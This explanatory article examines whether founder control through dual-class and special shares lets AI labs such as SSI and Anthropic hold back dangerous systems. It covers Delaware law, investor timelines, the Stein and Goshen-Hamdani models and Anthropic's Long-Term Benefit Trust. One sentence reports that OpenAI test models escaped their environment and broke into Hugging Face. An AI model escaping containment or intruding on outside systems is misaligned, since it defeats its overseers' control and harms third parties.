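# Founder control and unilateral caution in AI labs

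## What does it mean for one founder to be able to hold back an AI system?

Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded the American AI company Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. The company aims to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people. When the chip maker Nvidia took a large stake in SSI in July 2026, the company was valued at $32 billion but had no product, no revenue and no plans to sell anything soon, as Dina reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

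Few companies could raise money on those terms. The founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) say on its website that their business model keeps safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", but they did not explain at the launch how investors would earn a return, as Hetzner noted in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (2024). SSI has since become the usual example in the argument that founder control makes unilateral caution possible. Founder control means that one founder, or a small group of them, can decide any shareholder or board vote, however little of the company they own. Unilateral caution means that a lab slows, limits or withholds a system because of its risks, to its own disadvantage, while no law or agreement binds its rivals to do the same. According to the argument, a founder whom nobody can outvote can hold back a dangerous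 system when an ordinary chief executive would have to release it or lose the job.

### Who decides in a company

Many American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law is the usual reference. By default, a board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do, under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum; committees*. Shareholders don't manage the company themselves, but they elect the directors at an annual meeting, where the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority, unless the company has chosen another rule, under Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it. The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its company law. Whether and when to release an AI model is a strategic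 decision of this kind.

A chief executive who wants to delay a release depends on the board, and the board depends on whoever holds most of the votes. Holders of a majority can normally remove any or all of the directors without cause. If the directors serve staggered terms, however, shareholders usually need a cause, and if one class of shares has the right to elect its own director, only that class can remove that director without cause. Within those limits, investors with most of the votes who want a release can elect directors who also want it, and those directors can replace the chief executive.

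Founders avoid this by separating votes from ownership. Each share carries one vote by default, but a company's charter can change that. Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* allows a company to issue classes of shares with full, limited or no voting power. A company with at least two classes of shares that differ in voting power is called a dual-class company. The shares with extra votes are called supervoting shares, and founders usually hold them.

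The arithmetic is more generous to founders than one might expect. Suppose supervoting shares carry k votes each and ordinary shares carry one. The founder owns a fraction s of all the shares, every one of them supervoting, and everybody else holds ordinary shares. The founder then casts

ks / (ks + 1 − s)

of the votes, which is more than half as soon as s is greater than 1/(k + 1). With ten votes a share the threshold is one eleventh, so a founder who owns slightly more than 9 per cent of the company can outvote all the other shareholders together.

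SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is a large recent case. It listed on the stock market in June 2026 with supervoting shares that carry ten votes each. Musk has about 42 per cent of the economic stake (the claim on the company's value) and more than 80 per cent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026). The formula would give him 88 per cent if he alone held supervoting shares, but a few other insiders also hold some. Adams and Ferreira count such structures in about 10 per cent of American stock market listings in 2000 and about 35 per cent in 2025. Most of the companies that recently listed this way are technology companies run by their founders and backed by venture capital.

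A founder can control a company without holding a majority of the votes. The Delaware Code also counts someone as a "controlling stockholder" if they have the right to name most of the board, or if they hold at least a third of the votes and have enough managerial authority to wield the same power as a majority holder. This definition is meant only for policing deals between a company and the person who controls it, but it is a reasonable guide to control in practice. Under the last test, whether a founder and chief executive with 35 per cent of the votes is in control depends on how the company actually works.

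Even a founder with 80 per cent of the votes acts through directors, who owe loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders. These duties still leave room for caution. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts do not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest take carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly. A board is probably safe if it delays a model because an accident could ruin the company. Its legal position is weaker if it openly gives up shareholders' money to benefit strangers, since it still has to consider what is best for stockholders. In most real cases, though, a competent lawyer could describe a delay meant to protect strangers as one that protects the company.

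### Why investors have timelines

Venture capital firms mostly invest other people's money. Pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and university endowments commit capital to a fund that typically has a fixed life of ten years, as Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (2021). The managers buy stakes in young companies during the first few years and later have to cash out through a stock market listing or the sale of the company to a bigger one. Successful sales usually come seven to ten years after the investment. The managers of a fund that opened in 2022 and backed an AI lab in 2024 would want to cash out by about 2032, whether or not anyone knew by then how to make the lab's systems safe.

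The next funding round comes much sooner than that. Venture investors pay in stages because they know so little about a young company. They put in enough to learn something and keep the option to add more if early results look good or walk away if they look poor. Early investors also tend to rely on larger funds to take over before the company makes any money, so they have to guess what those funds will want to see. Janeway and colleagues describe a model in which a healthy startup fails to get funding only because its potential backers expect other investors to be short of money later. They also cite evidence that in downturns venture firms favour companies that will soon cover their own costs, or save their money for companies they already own. A lab with nothing to show would struggle to raise money in such a market.

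Insulation is the protection of a company's decisions from investors who want revenue, growth or a sale by a certain date. Supervoting shares provide much of this protection because they stop impatient investors from dismissing the founder or forcing a sale, but they do not oblige anyone to fund the next round. How much insulation a founder gets also depends on the market at the time of the deal. When money is plentiful, venture firms reportedly compete for the best companies by promising to interfere less, and founders get terms that make them hard to replace.

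SSI's investors include venture firms such as Sequoia Capital, which says it first backed SSI in 2024. Nvidia is also a shareholder, but it has chips to sell and no ten-year fund to wind up, so it has no obvious date by which it must get its money back.

### Four things that people call caution

A lab can hold back an AI system by selling no product, delaying the public release of a finished system, or restricting access, for example to a few vetted customers. It can also decline to train a system at all, or train one and decline to use it inside the company. People call all of these "caution", but they differ in how much the lab gives up and which dangers they address.

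A lab that sells nothing gives up revenue and doesn't have to please customers, but this alone protects nobody. Delaying a release keeps the system away from people who would misuse it and gives the lab time to find faults, but the lab loses more by waiting once competitors are selling something similar. Restricting access can bring in some revenue while keeping out most people who would misuse the system, as long as the lab chooses its customers well and nobody steals the model.

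Declining to train or use a system is the only one of the four that deals with dangers inside the lab. An unreleased model can still do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test, one of them not yet released, escaped their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026). A lab can also use an unreleased model to speed up work on the next one. This kind of restraint is the hardest for outsiders to check, because a training run that never happened leaves little evidence.

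A lab can avoid selling products without holding back its AI system. Suppose a rich founder pays for everything at an AI lab called Larch, which has never charged anyone. Larch trains the largest model it can afford. On the day training ends, it posts the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) online for anyone to download, and that same week it sets the model to work designing a successor. Larch has not delayed anything, restricted access, or held back from any training run or internal use.

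Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is more reserved than Larch, but we can't tell how much more from the fact that it sells nothing. SSI plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and it expects Nvidia's money to increase its compute (the hardware and running time for training and operating models) tenfold within a year. A lab can only delay the release of a system it has finished, and whether SSI had one in its first two years is not publicly known. In August 2026, the Globes newspaper report *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be close.

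### Being able to wait and wanting to

Founder control lets a founder hold back an AI system, because nobody can force a release, but it does not make the founder want to. People who argue for founder control often assume that a founder who can wait will choose to. If a founder has 80 per cent of the votes, we know the founder will win a dispute about a release, but not which side the founder will take.

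Adams and Ferreira make a similar point about business vision in general. Separating votes from ownership can give a visionary room to pursue a good idea, but it also protects visionaries when they are wrong, as they sometimes are. With AI systems, a founder with enough votes to refuse impatient investors can also ignore a worried board, whether that founder is careful or reckless. Founders may also want control for reasons that have little to do with holding a system back. Musk defended his demand for more control at Tesla, his car company, by saying he was not comfortable building "a robot army" there if shareholders might then throw him out.

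A founder's power to hold back an AI system can be less secure than it looks, because it lasts only as long as the founder keeps the controlling votes. Adams and Ferreira find no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than other chief executives. One explanation, from theoretical work they review, is that control is easier to sell in these companies. In an ordinary company, a buyer who could run the business better has to acquire a large block of shares, and the seller knows more about what those shares are worth. The seller holds out for a high price, and the deal may collapse. In a dual-class company, far fewer shares need to change hands, so disagreement over their price is less of an obstacle. This evidence is only suggestive for AI labs, because the data are descriptive and cover listed companies, while many labs are private.

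People with enough votes to make a decision may also be unable to uphold it. In November 2023, Sutskever and three other directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which controlled the company, had enough votes to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and did so. The decision threatened to break up the company, as Hetzner recounts. Sutskever soon called for Altman's return, and the directors could not uphold the removal.

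### When restraint counts as evidence

A founder's disposition is hard to observe until someone pressures them. A real case should meet five conditions to support the argument for founder control. A lab can fail one and still have behaved well, but then something other than the founder's control may explain what it did.

1. The founder had control at the time, through a majority of the votes, the right to name most of the board, or equivalent power. Otherwise the credit may belong to a board, a parent company or a regulator.

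2. The restraint cost money. Lost sales count, and so does a lower valuation. A lab that shelves a model because it is too expensive to run, or because nobody would pay for it, has given up very little.

3. The motive was risk to others. Labs also hold systems back because they are short of compute, want to hide their methods from competitors, or fear lawsuits. What the founder wrote before the decision is better evidence than an explanation afterwards, and it helps a lot if the lab said in advance which safety tests the system had to pass before release.

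4. Investors or rivals pushed the other way. If nobody was pressing for a release, the founder's votes made no difference, and a hired chief executive would probably have waited too.

5. It lasted. There is no natural cut-off here, and any number of months would be somewhat arbitrary. A fortnight of extra testing is routine. Restraint that continues after a rival has released a comparable system, or through a funding round in which investors asked for a product, is much stronger evidence.

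## Why might a controlling founder find it easier to wait?

According to the argument for founder control, investors reward a lab for releasing early, but a founder with most of the votes can refuse them. The argument also assumes that the founder cares about harm to people outside the company, which investors don't consider, so the lab can wait when an ordinary company would release. Economists and lawyers developed most of the underlying theory for other purposes, such as explaining why companies underinvest or why Henry Ford repeatedly clashed with his investors, and it only partly fits an AI lab.

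### Why investors might reward haste

A lab can make a sensible delay without losing its investors' support. If waiting makes the lab more valuable, its share price should rise as soon as investors learn of the plan, so even those who intend to sell next week will gain. In *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, Froot, Perold and Stein make this point about a company that modernises, where traders can gain without holding the shares until the investment pays off. Michael Jensen, an economist who saw stock market pressure as healthy discipline, thought managers neglected the long run only if they cared too little about the share price or misunderstood what moved it.

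In Stein's model (*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, 1989), managers sacrifice later earnings to raise current ones, even though investors are perfectly rational. Investors can't see how good a company is, so they use this year's earnings to predict later ones. A manager can raise this year's earnings by skimping on things outsiders can't see, such as looking after customers, but the company then earns less next year. Investors know that managers do this and discount the reported earnings. Because they can't see whether a particular manager has stopped, they would discount her earnings too, and her company would look worse than it is. She therefore keeps skimping, even though investors aren't fooled.

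Stein works out how far she goes. Let b be the amount she borrows from next year's earnings, and c(b) what the company loses next year in return. In equilibrium

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r]

The left side is next year's cost of the last dollar borrowed. On the right, r is the discount rate, π is the fraction of her shares she expects to sell at today's price, and α is the weight investors give to current earnings when they forecast future ones. If π is zero, she stops borrowing when the last dollar costs 1 + r, which is best for the company. As an illustration, if the discount rate is 10 per cent, π is 0.1 and α is 0.5, the last dollar costs $1.83 next year, so she is turning down investments that would return as much as 83 per cent. If α is 0.05 instead, the last dollar costs $1.28.

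Investors are more patient with start-ups because start-ups have a low α. When a company's future depends on a product that nobody has developed yet, investors can learn little about that future from this year's loss. Stein repeats a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." An AI lab with nothing to sell gets some of this patience, but it may lose it once customers start paying and investors can treat every quarter's revenue as evidence. This is one argument for SSI's "straight shot", its plan to go directly to superintelligence with no earlier products. Investors in such a lab will still look for signs of progress, however, and a released model is about the clearest sign.

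The evidence on listed companies mostly supports Stein. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites surveys in which companies demanded higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital justified, and gave up profitable investments to meet earnings targets. Jensen cited McConnell and Muscarella (1985), who found that share prices outside the oil industry rose when companies announced more investment. Stein answers that managers under pressure approve only their best projects, so investors welcome the ones they hear about. We have much less evidence on private AI labs. Their investors probably prefer an early release to a late one, but it is hard to say how strongly.

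This theory has a more basic limitation when applied to AI safety, because it explains only delays that eventually benefit shareholders. Stein's manager hurts her own company by hurrying, so protecting her from the market would produce delays that make its shareholders richer in the end. But if a delay costs the company money and benefits only outsiders, even an investor with unlimited patience would oppose it on financial grounds, so founder control has to overcome investors' indifference to outsiders as well as their impatience.

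### What votes can't stop

A founder's votes are most useful against a takeover. *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (Stein, 1988) explains that when shareholders are poorly informed, a temporary dip in earnings can leave a company's shares underpriced and attract a buyer, so managers boost current profits to prevent it. Activist hedge funds that compete for board seats have since replaced hostile bids as the main threat to managers, according to research by Libson and Hannes (2025) that Adams and Ferreira review. A founder with a majority of the votes can defeat both hostile bids and activist campaigns.

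Takeovers are one reason for a manager to care about today's share price. In Stein's account, another is that the company will soon have to sell new shares to pay for its plans. Supervoting shares don't remove this second reason.

The pressure can also come from employees and suppliers who own a claim on the company's future profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, calls them "superstakeholders". AI labs depend unusually heavily on a few skilled researchers and on the computing resources of large technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both designed their boards to resist shareholders, but according to the chapter they remained vulnerable to pressure from staff and suppliers who also want profit. Such pressure reversed Altman's dismissal from OpenAI without a shareholder vote, when employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft, which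 was both an investor and a supplier.

A founder with supervoting shares could face the same threat. Researchers who take much of their pay in shares lose money if a delay lowers the company's valuation, and a rival will often hire them. But OpenAI's staff were defending their chief executive against the board, so a founder whom the staff trust is probably in a stronger position than those directors were. We can't tell from the episode what the staff would have done if Altman himself had wanted to hold a model back.

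### Whether founders care more about outsiders

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose term "amoral drift" gave the Harvard chapter its title, offer one reason to expect more from a controlling founder. They explain how shareholders with ordinary consciences can end up owning a company that does harm. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to make it more profitable by making it dirty. Each small shareholder knows that her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for the harm, and she sells. The board foresees this and, to keep control, adopts the dirty strategy before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales suggest dual-class shares as one defence for a founder who wants to keep her company clean.

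A founder who holds most of the votes can't tell herself that her decision made no difference. If the system hurts people, the newspapers will also name her, not ten thousand shareholders. This is a reason to think she will feel more responsible than they do, but it isn't strong evidence that she will act on the feeling.

Some investors also have a financial reason to worry about AI accidents. A pension fund that owns a small piece of nearly every large company would lose money if an accident damaged the rest of the economy, even if the lab that caused it did well. A controlling founder usually has most of her wealth in one company, so she has less financial reason than the pension fund to worry about damage to other companies.

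### What founders want control for

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) argues that founders want control for more than resisting takeovers. It defines an entrepreneur's idiosyncratic vision as any business strategy that she believes will earn more than the market rate of return. Investors may come to doubt the strategy halfway through. They can't easily tell whether poor results come from bad luck, laziness or a bad idea, so they want the right to dismiss her or close the business, while she wants control so that she can finish carrying out the strategy. The two sides can disagree even if they have the same information, because the business is complicated and its future is uncertain.

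The main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first firm, the Detroit Automobile Company, and wanted it to make and sell cars immediately. Ford insisted on perfecting the design first, and after frustration on both sides the investors shut the company down. At his second firm he again resisted going straight into production. The investors replaced him with Henry Leland, renamed the company Cadillac and successfully produced the car that Ford had designed. Ford kept control of his third firm, the Ford Motor Company, and became famous.

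The story shows that control can let a founder wait, but it doesn't show that waiting was right, and Goshen and Hamdani don't claim that it does. Cadillac also succeeded, using Ford's design, so the second group of investors may have been partly right. An AI lab would have a harder time than Ford explaining a delay. Investors who see no release can't easily tell whether the model is dangerous or merely disappointing, and a founder who has failed to build anything good has a strong incentive to blame safety.

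Goshen and Hamdani's theory concerns plans for profit, such as Ford's wait for a better car. The founder and her investors share the profit in proportion to what they own. A safety delay counts as idiosyncratic vision if the founder thinks it will be profitable, perhaps because customers will trust the lab more or because an accident would destroy it. It doesn't count if she expects the company to lose money but wants to protect strangers anyway.

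Goshen and Hamdani distinguish a vision of this kind from rewards that only the founder enjoys, such as pride, fame and political power. Building the first superintelligence could bring her a great deal of all three. A founder may therefore want control both to carry out a careful plan and to be first, and outsiders would have trouble telling which mattered more.

### A delay in numbers

Suppose a lab has a finished model. Delaying its release would cost the company D and avert harm to others worth A. The founder has enough votes to decide alone and owns a fraction s of the company, so the delay costs her sD. Let w be the weight she puts on others' harm: at w = 0.1 she would give up ten cents to spare strangers a dollar of damage. She waits when

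wA > sD

Suppose D is $2 billion, A is $3 billion and s is 5 per cent. The delay costs her $100 million, and she waits if w is above about 0.03, which requires only a little altruism. The other shareholders lose $1.9 billion between them, and would release at once if they held the votes and cared only about money.

Now suppose that being first is worth B to her personally, in fame or influence, and that she loses it by waiting. The condition becomes

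wA > sD + B

If B is $600 million, w has to exceed about 0.23. A founder with w = 0.1 values the averted harm at $300 million. With the same votes, stake and danger in both cases, she waits in the first, where waiting costs her $100 million, and releases in the second, where it costs her $700 million.

| Founder's stake | Waits if w is above | Waits if w is above, when being first is worth $600 million to her |
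|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Holding a small stake but a large share of the votes weakens investor pressure on a founder, because other shareholders bear most of the cost of delay, but it doesn't reduce her own ambition. If she values being first at $600 million, she won't wait unless w is above 0.20, however small her stake. Supervoting shares can't lower that threshold, and they may make it matter more by taking away other people's power to overrule her.

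The same arithmetic explains why investors dislike this arrangement even if the founder means well. With a 5 per cent stake, w = 0.1 and no wish to be first, she would delay the model to avert any harm above $1 billion, although the delay would cost the company $2 billion and other shareholders would bear 95 per cent of that. If she owned the whole company, she would bear the full cost and, with the same w, would release the model even with $3 billion of harm at stake.

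A founder's estimate of the harm matters as much as her conscience. A founder with w = 0.1 who estimates the harm at $900 million when it is really $3 billion will release the model even if she has no desire for fame. People who have spent years on a system are not well placed to judge how dangerous it is, and nobody may have the power to correct a controlling founder. B can also be negative, because a founder who has built her reputation on safety may lose standing by releasing early. Her ambition then gives her another reason to wait.

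These numbers are invented, and real founders don't calculate like this. The example also assumes that no rival releases a similar model while she waits, which would change both the cost of waiting and the harm it prevents. It also leaves out the chance that she gives up control. Adams and Ferreira cite evidence that a change of control becomes more likely when insiders reduce their economic stake but keep their votes. So the small stake that means she loses little money by waiting may also make her less likely to be in control when the decision is made.

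### Founders who make the argument themselves

Mark Zuckerberg has long credited Facebook's share structure with protecting his plans. Fortune (2015) reported that he cited it as one way he kept control, with a majority of the votes but not of the shares. He went further in an April 2018 podcast interview, which the company publicised as *Mark Zuckerberg in Wide-Ranging Conversation With Ezra Klein*. He argued that his control prevented short-term shareholders from dictating to the company and let it design its products around the long-term interests of its community. This is close to the full argument for founder control, because he claimed to use his freedom for people other than shareholders.

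Elon Musk applied a version of it to AI. In January 2024 he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 per cent of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build such products outside the company (Chan and Lew, 2024, *Musk wants 25% voting control of Tesla*). He owned almost 13 per cent of Tesla at the time, having sold almost $40 billion of its shares in 2022 to help pay for Twitter. Because Tesla has only one class of shares, selling them also reduced his voting power.

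The news site Teslarati reported that on an earnings call later that month, Musk said he wanted no more money, only to be "an effective steward of very powerful technology", and that dual-class shares would be ideal. He said a 25 per cent stake would give him strong influence without letting him control Tesla, so he was not asking for founder control in the strict sense. With his existing stake, he said, a shareholder advisory firm's recommendation could be enough to get him voted out (Fortune, 2024). *Elon Musk wants more control of Tesla* (Gerut, 2025) reports that in July 2025 he again said he feared activist shareholders but wanted "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

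More than three-quarters of Tesla's shareholders agreed to Elon Musk's terms in November 2025, approving a new pay deal despite objections from CalPERS, the largest US public pension fund, which was worried about his growing control, the German broadcaster DW reported. He would hold 28.8 per cent of the voting shares if he met every target, according to Michigan Public (2025). Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said the deal was less about pay than about voting influence. New York State's comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, called it "pay for unchecked power".

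A stake of that size could amount to a veto. Gerut reported that Tesla's bylaws required shareholder proposals to win two-thirds of all outstanding shares, including those whose owners don't vote, and that the board had tried and failed to remove the rule. With 28.8 per cent against a proposal, it would fail if the holders of just under 5 per cent more opposed it or didn't vote.

Musk's demand is good evidence that founders value protection from investors and connect it with powerful AI, but it is weak evidence for caution. He wanted the votes to build AI and robots at Tesla, and his alternative was to build them elsewhere. Nothing he asked for obliged him to delay or withhold a system, or to say in advance what would make him do so.

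### Control with no end date

Legal scholars have mostly argued about how long a founder's control should last. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, point to the substantial costs and governance risks of long-term dual-class structures in listed companies. The argument for control weakens over time. Investors who back a founder at 30 know something about her judgement, but much less about what it will be at 60. She may also sell shares over the years while keeping her votes, so she bears less of the cost of her mistakes. In the worked example, selling shares reduces what a delay costs her, as it would for any other decision that shareholders would pay for.

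A common remedy is a sunset clause, which ends the founder's extra votes after a set period or event. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Against Mandatory Sunset for Dual Class Firms* (2019) argues against making such clauses compulsory because sophisticated investors negotiate the terms when a company lists, some founders accept a sunset voluntarily, and dual-class listings had stayed below 20 per cent of the total. The share has since risen well past that level, which weakens the last point. Research hasn't settled the wider dispute. Adams and Ferreira called the evidence on dual-class shares and company value inconclusive in 2008, and they still do.

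*The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026) applies the objection to AI companies. Open MIC, a shareholder advocacy group, published it in May, shortly before SpaceX listed. The group warned that only Musk himself would be able to remove him as chief executive of SpaceX, the same situation he had said he didn't want at Tesla. It argued that AI is too consequential for a few "founder kings" to govern without answering to investors or the public, and urged investors to press OpenAI and Anthropic for better terms before the companies listed, while investors still had leverage.

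Open MIC also blames founder control at social media companies for real-world harm and persistently poor returns. The claim about returns goes further than the research Adams and Ferreira review, but Open MIC's point about accountability doesn't depend on returns. If a founder is reckless, shareholders with votes might be the only people inside the company's legal structure who could stop her.

Open MIC expects shareholders to slow a lab down, while the argument for founder control depends on shareholders speeding it up. Both can be right because shareholders differ. A public pension fund may well vote for caution, but a venture fund nearing the end of its term probably won't. When a lab lists on the stock market, investors like the pension fund usually replace some of the venture funds, so founder control may do more for caution before the listing than after it.

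A sunset clause could allow for this, but its date would be hard to choose. Ten years of protection might seem generous for a software company. At an AI lab, the protection could expire a month before the founder has to decide whether to release the lab's most dangerous system yet, or it could leave a reckless founder in charge of that decision.

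## How much control do the founders of AI labs hold?

Founders usually own a smaller share of their company after every funding round, because the company issues new shares to investors. Supervoting shares slow the loss of votes. If a founder owns a fraction s of the company in shares with k votes each, and all other shares carry one vote, she casts ks / (ks + 1 − s) of the votes. At ten votes a share, she keeps her majority until her stake falls to about 9.1 per cent.

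| Founder's ownership | Votes at one vote a share | Votes at ten votes a share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 81% |
| 15% | 15% | 64% |
| 8% | 8% | 47% |

A founder's share of the vote falls slowly at first and then quickly as her stake shrinks. If her stake falls from 30 to 15 per cent of the company, she loses 17 percentage points of the vote, and she loses another 17 when it falls to 8 per cent. Suppose a lab issues enough new shares in each funding round to give the new investors a fifth of the company, and the founder never sells any of hers. If she starts with 30 per cent, she owns just under 10 per cent after five rounds and still casts 52 per cent of the votes, but the sixth round takes her below half.

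A company can put that moment off by issuing shares with no vote at all. If other people hold a fraction n of the company in non-voting shares, the founder needs only

s > (1 − n) / (k + 1)

With ten votes a share and 45 per cent of the company in non-voting shares, she keeps her majority down to 5 per cent.

Investors have mostly accepted such terms at technology companies. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. He also found that, among technology companies that have listed since 1980, those with more than one class of shares did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks in their first three years of trading, while those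 with a single class did 2.4 points worse. Investors may give the best companies more generous terms, so the gap doesn't show that founder control raised returns.

### Musk, Zuckerberg and the founders of Google

SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models, so Musk's voting control of SpaceX also gives him control of the lab. He holds about 42 per cent of the economic stake. If he alone held supervoting shares, SpaceX could issue about 3.6 new shares for every existing one before he lost his voting majority. The real limit is somewhat lower because a few other insiders also hold supervoting shares. SpaceX also has rocket and satellite businesses, so a delay at xAI would cost its shareholders proportionally less than those of a company that made only AI models.

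Mark Zuckerberg has less room to dilute his stake in Meta without losing control. He casts about 60 per cent of the votes, according to Webull, a brokerage site. Meta's supervoting shares carry ten votes each, which implies that he owns about 13 per cent of the company. He would lose his majority if Meta issued new voting shares equal to roughly 43 per cent of those outstanding, assuming he sold none of his own in the meantime.

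Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, kept control of its parent company, Alphabet, because their shares carry ten votes each and nearly half of Alphabet's shares carry none. In 2025 they together cast slightly more than half of the votes while owning well under a tenth of the company. Neither has a majority alone, and neither is chief executive.

The founders of Alphabet's AI lab, Google DeepMind, sold the original DeepMind to Google in 2014. One of them, Demis Hassabis, still runs the lab and can argue for holding a model back, but he doesn't have the shareholder votes to insist on it. Founder control at Alphabet therefore protects the judgement of Page and Brin, who don't manage the lab day to day. If Hassabis and Alphabet's chief executive disagreed about a release, Page and Brin could decide it, if they agreed with each other and chose to intervene.

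### Anthropic's special share

Anthropic had a harder problem because its seven co-founders own so little of the company. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, published in August 2026, put the stake of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, at about 2 per cent. It is probably slightly lower, based on the share counts that Lichtenberg took from the company's prospectus. Each co-founder has about 240 million shares, and a separate block of 846.8 million shares makes up about 5 per cent of the company, so each co-founder owns roughly 1.4 per cent and the seven together own about 10 per cent.

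With ten votes a share, Anthropic's seven founders would have cast about 52 per cent of the votes, a narrow majority. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity in the company. After giving it away, they would own about 2 per cent of the company and cast about 17 per cent of the votes, so with ordinary supervoting shares they would have had to choose between keeping control and fulfilling the pledge.

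Anthropic's co-founders chose a different device, a single share whose voting power doesn't depend on how much of the company its holder owns. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the plan in September 2026, according to *The Information*'s "Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO". The company listed on Nasdaq in November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Its leaders had no extra votes before the listing, so what the company held back before then isn't evidence for supervoting power.

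Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One a share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
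| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote decides shareholder resolutions and elects three of the seven directors. The founders win it whenever they agree, and issuing more Class A shares doesn't dilute their voting power. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent. Those stakes, more than a quarter of the company, are entirely in Class N shares, which carry no general vote.

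The founders can't elect the rest of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four directors, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. The trust has no say in general shareholder votes. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that it also has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it influences the company mainly through the directors it picks. A Wall Street Journal article, republished in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reports that the trust can also block major decisions.

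Few chief executives are better protected from investor pressure than Amodei. If he wanted to hold back a model that investors wanted released, public shareholders would have too few votes to force its release, Amazon and Google would have none, and no investor would have a say over the trust's four board seats. Only the board could overrule him, and the trustees who choose most of its members gain nothing from an early release.

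If Amodei wants to release a model and the trust's directors think it too dangerous, they can outvote the other three and, if necessary, replace him. Musk or Zuckerberg could remove directors who tried this, but Anthropic's founders can't do so with their own votes, because the trust has the power to remove the directors it elects. This gives Anthropic a check on a reckless founder that ordinary supervoting shares don't provide, at least when every seat is full. In early October 2026, one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tied board vote (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). If the trust's three remaining directors had opposed the other three, Amodei would have decided the vote. Anthropic has since replaced that charter.

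In practice, the board may never consider whether to release a powerful but dangerous model, because the executives decide unless the directors step in. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board on such a release.

### When Anthropic's founders disagree

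The special share belongs to a company whose seven members decide by majority how to vote it. They are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dario Amodei therefore does not control the share alone, and even with his sister's vote he needs at least two of the others. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic has also called a co-founder, has no say in the vote.

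If the founders can't reach a majority, the special share follows the split among Class A votes, so the side with more Class A votes wins. The seven founders have worked together for years, but they could still divide over whether a model is too dangerous to sell, and investors would then decide any shareholder vote on the matter. Investors would gain less than at an ordinary company because the trust would still choose most of the board.

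Amodei would have some extra weight in such a vote. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, citing documents filed with the prospectus, that two irrevocable proxies let him vote the shares of two charities. Those votes hardly matter as long as the founders agree with each other.

The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders left in it for 90 days. This rule has no end date, so the founders' control could last for decades. Each founder can give away up to 98 per cent of their shares and still keep their say, and can name successors in a ranked list that Anthropic keeps confidential.

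According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust will still elect most of the board after the share goes, and the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. An investor who bought a majority of the Class A shares would then need more than one annual meeting to replace even the directors the trust doesn't choose.

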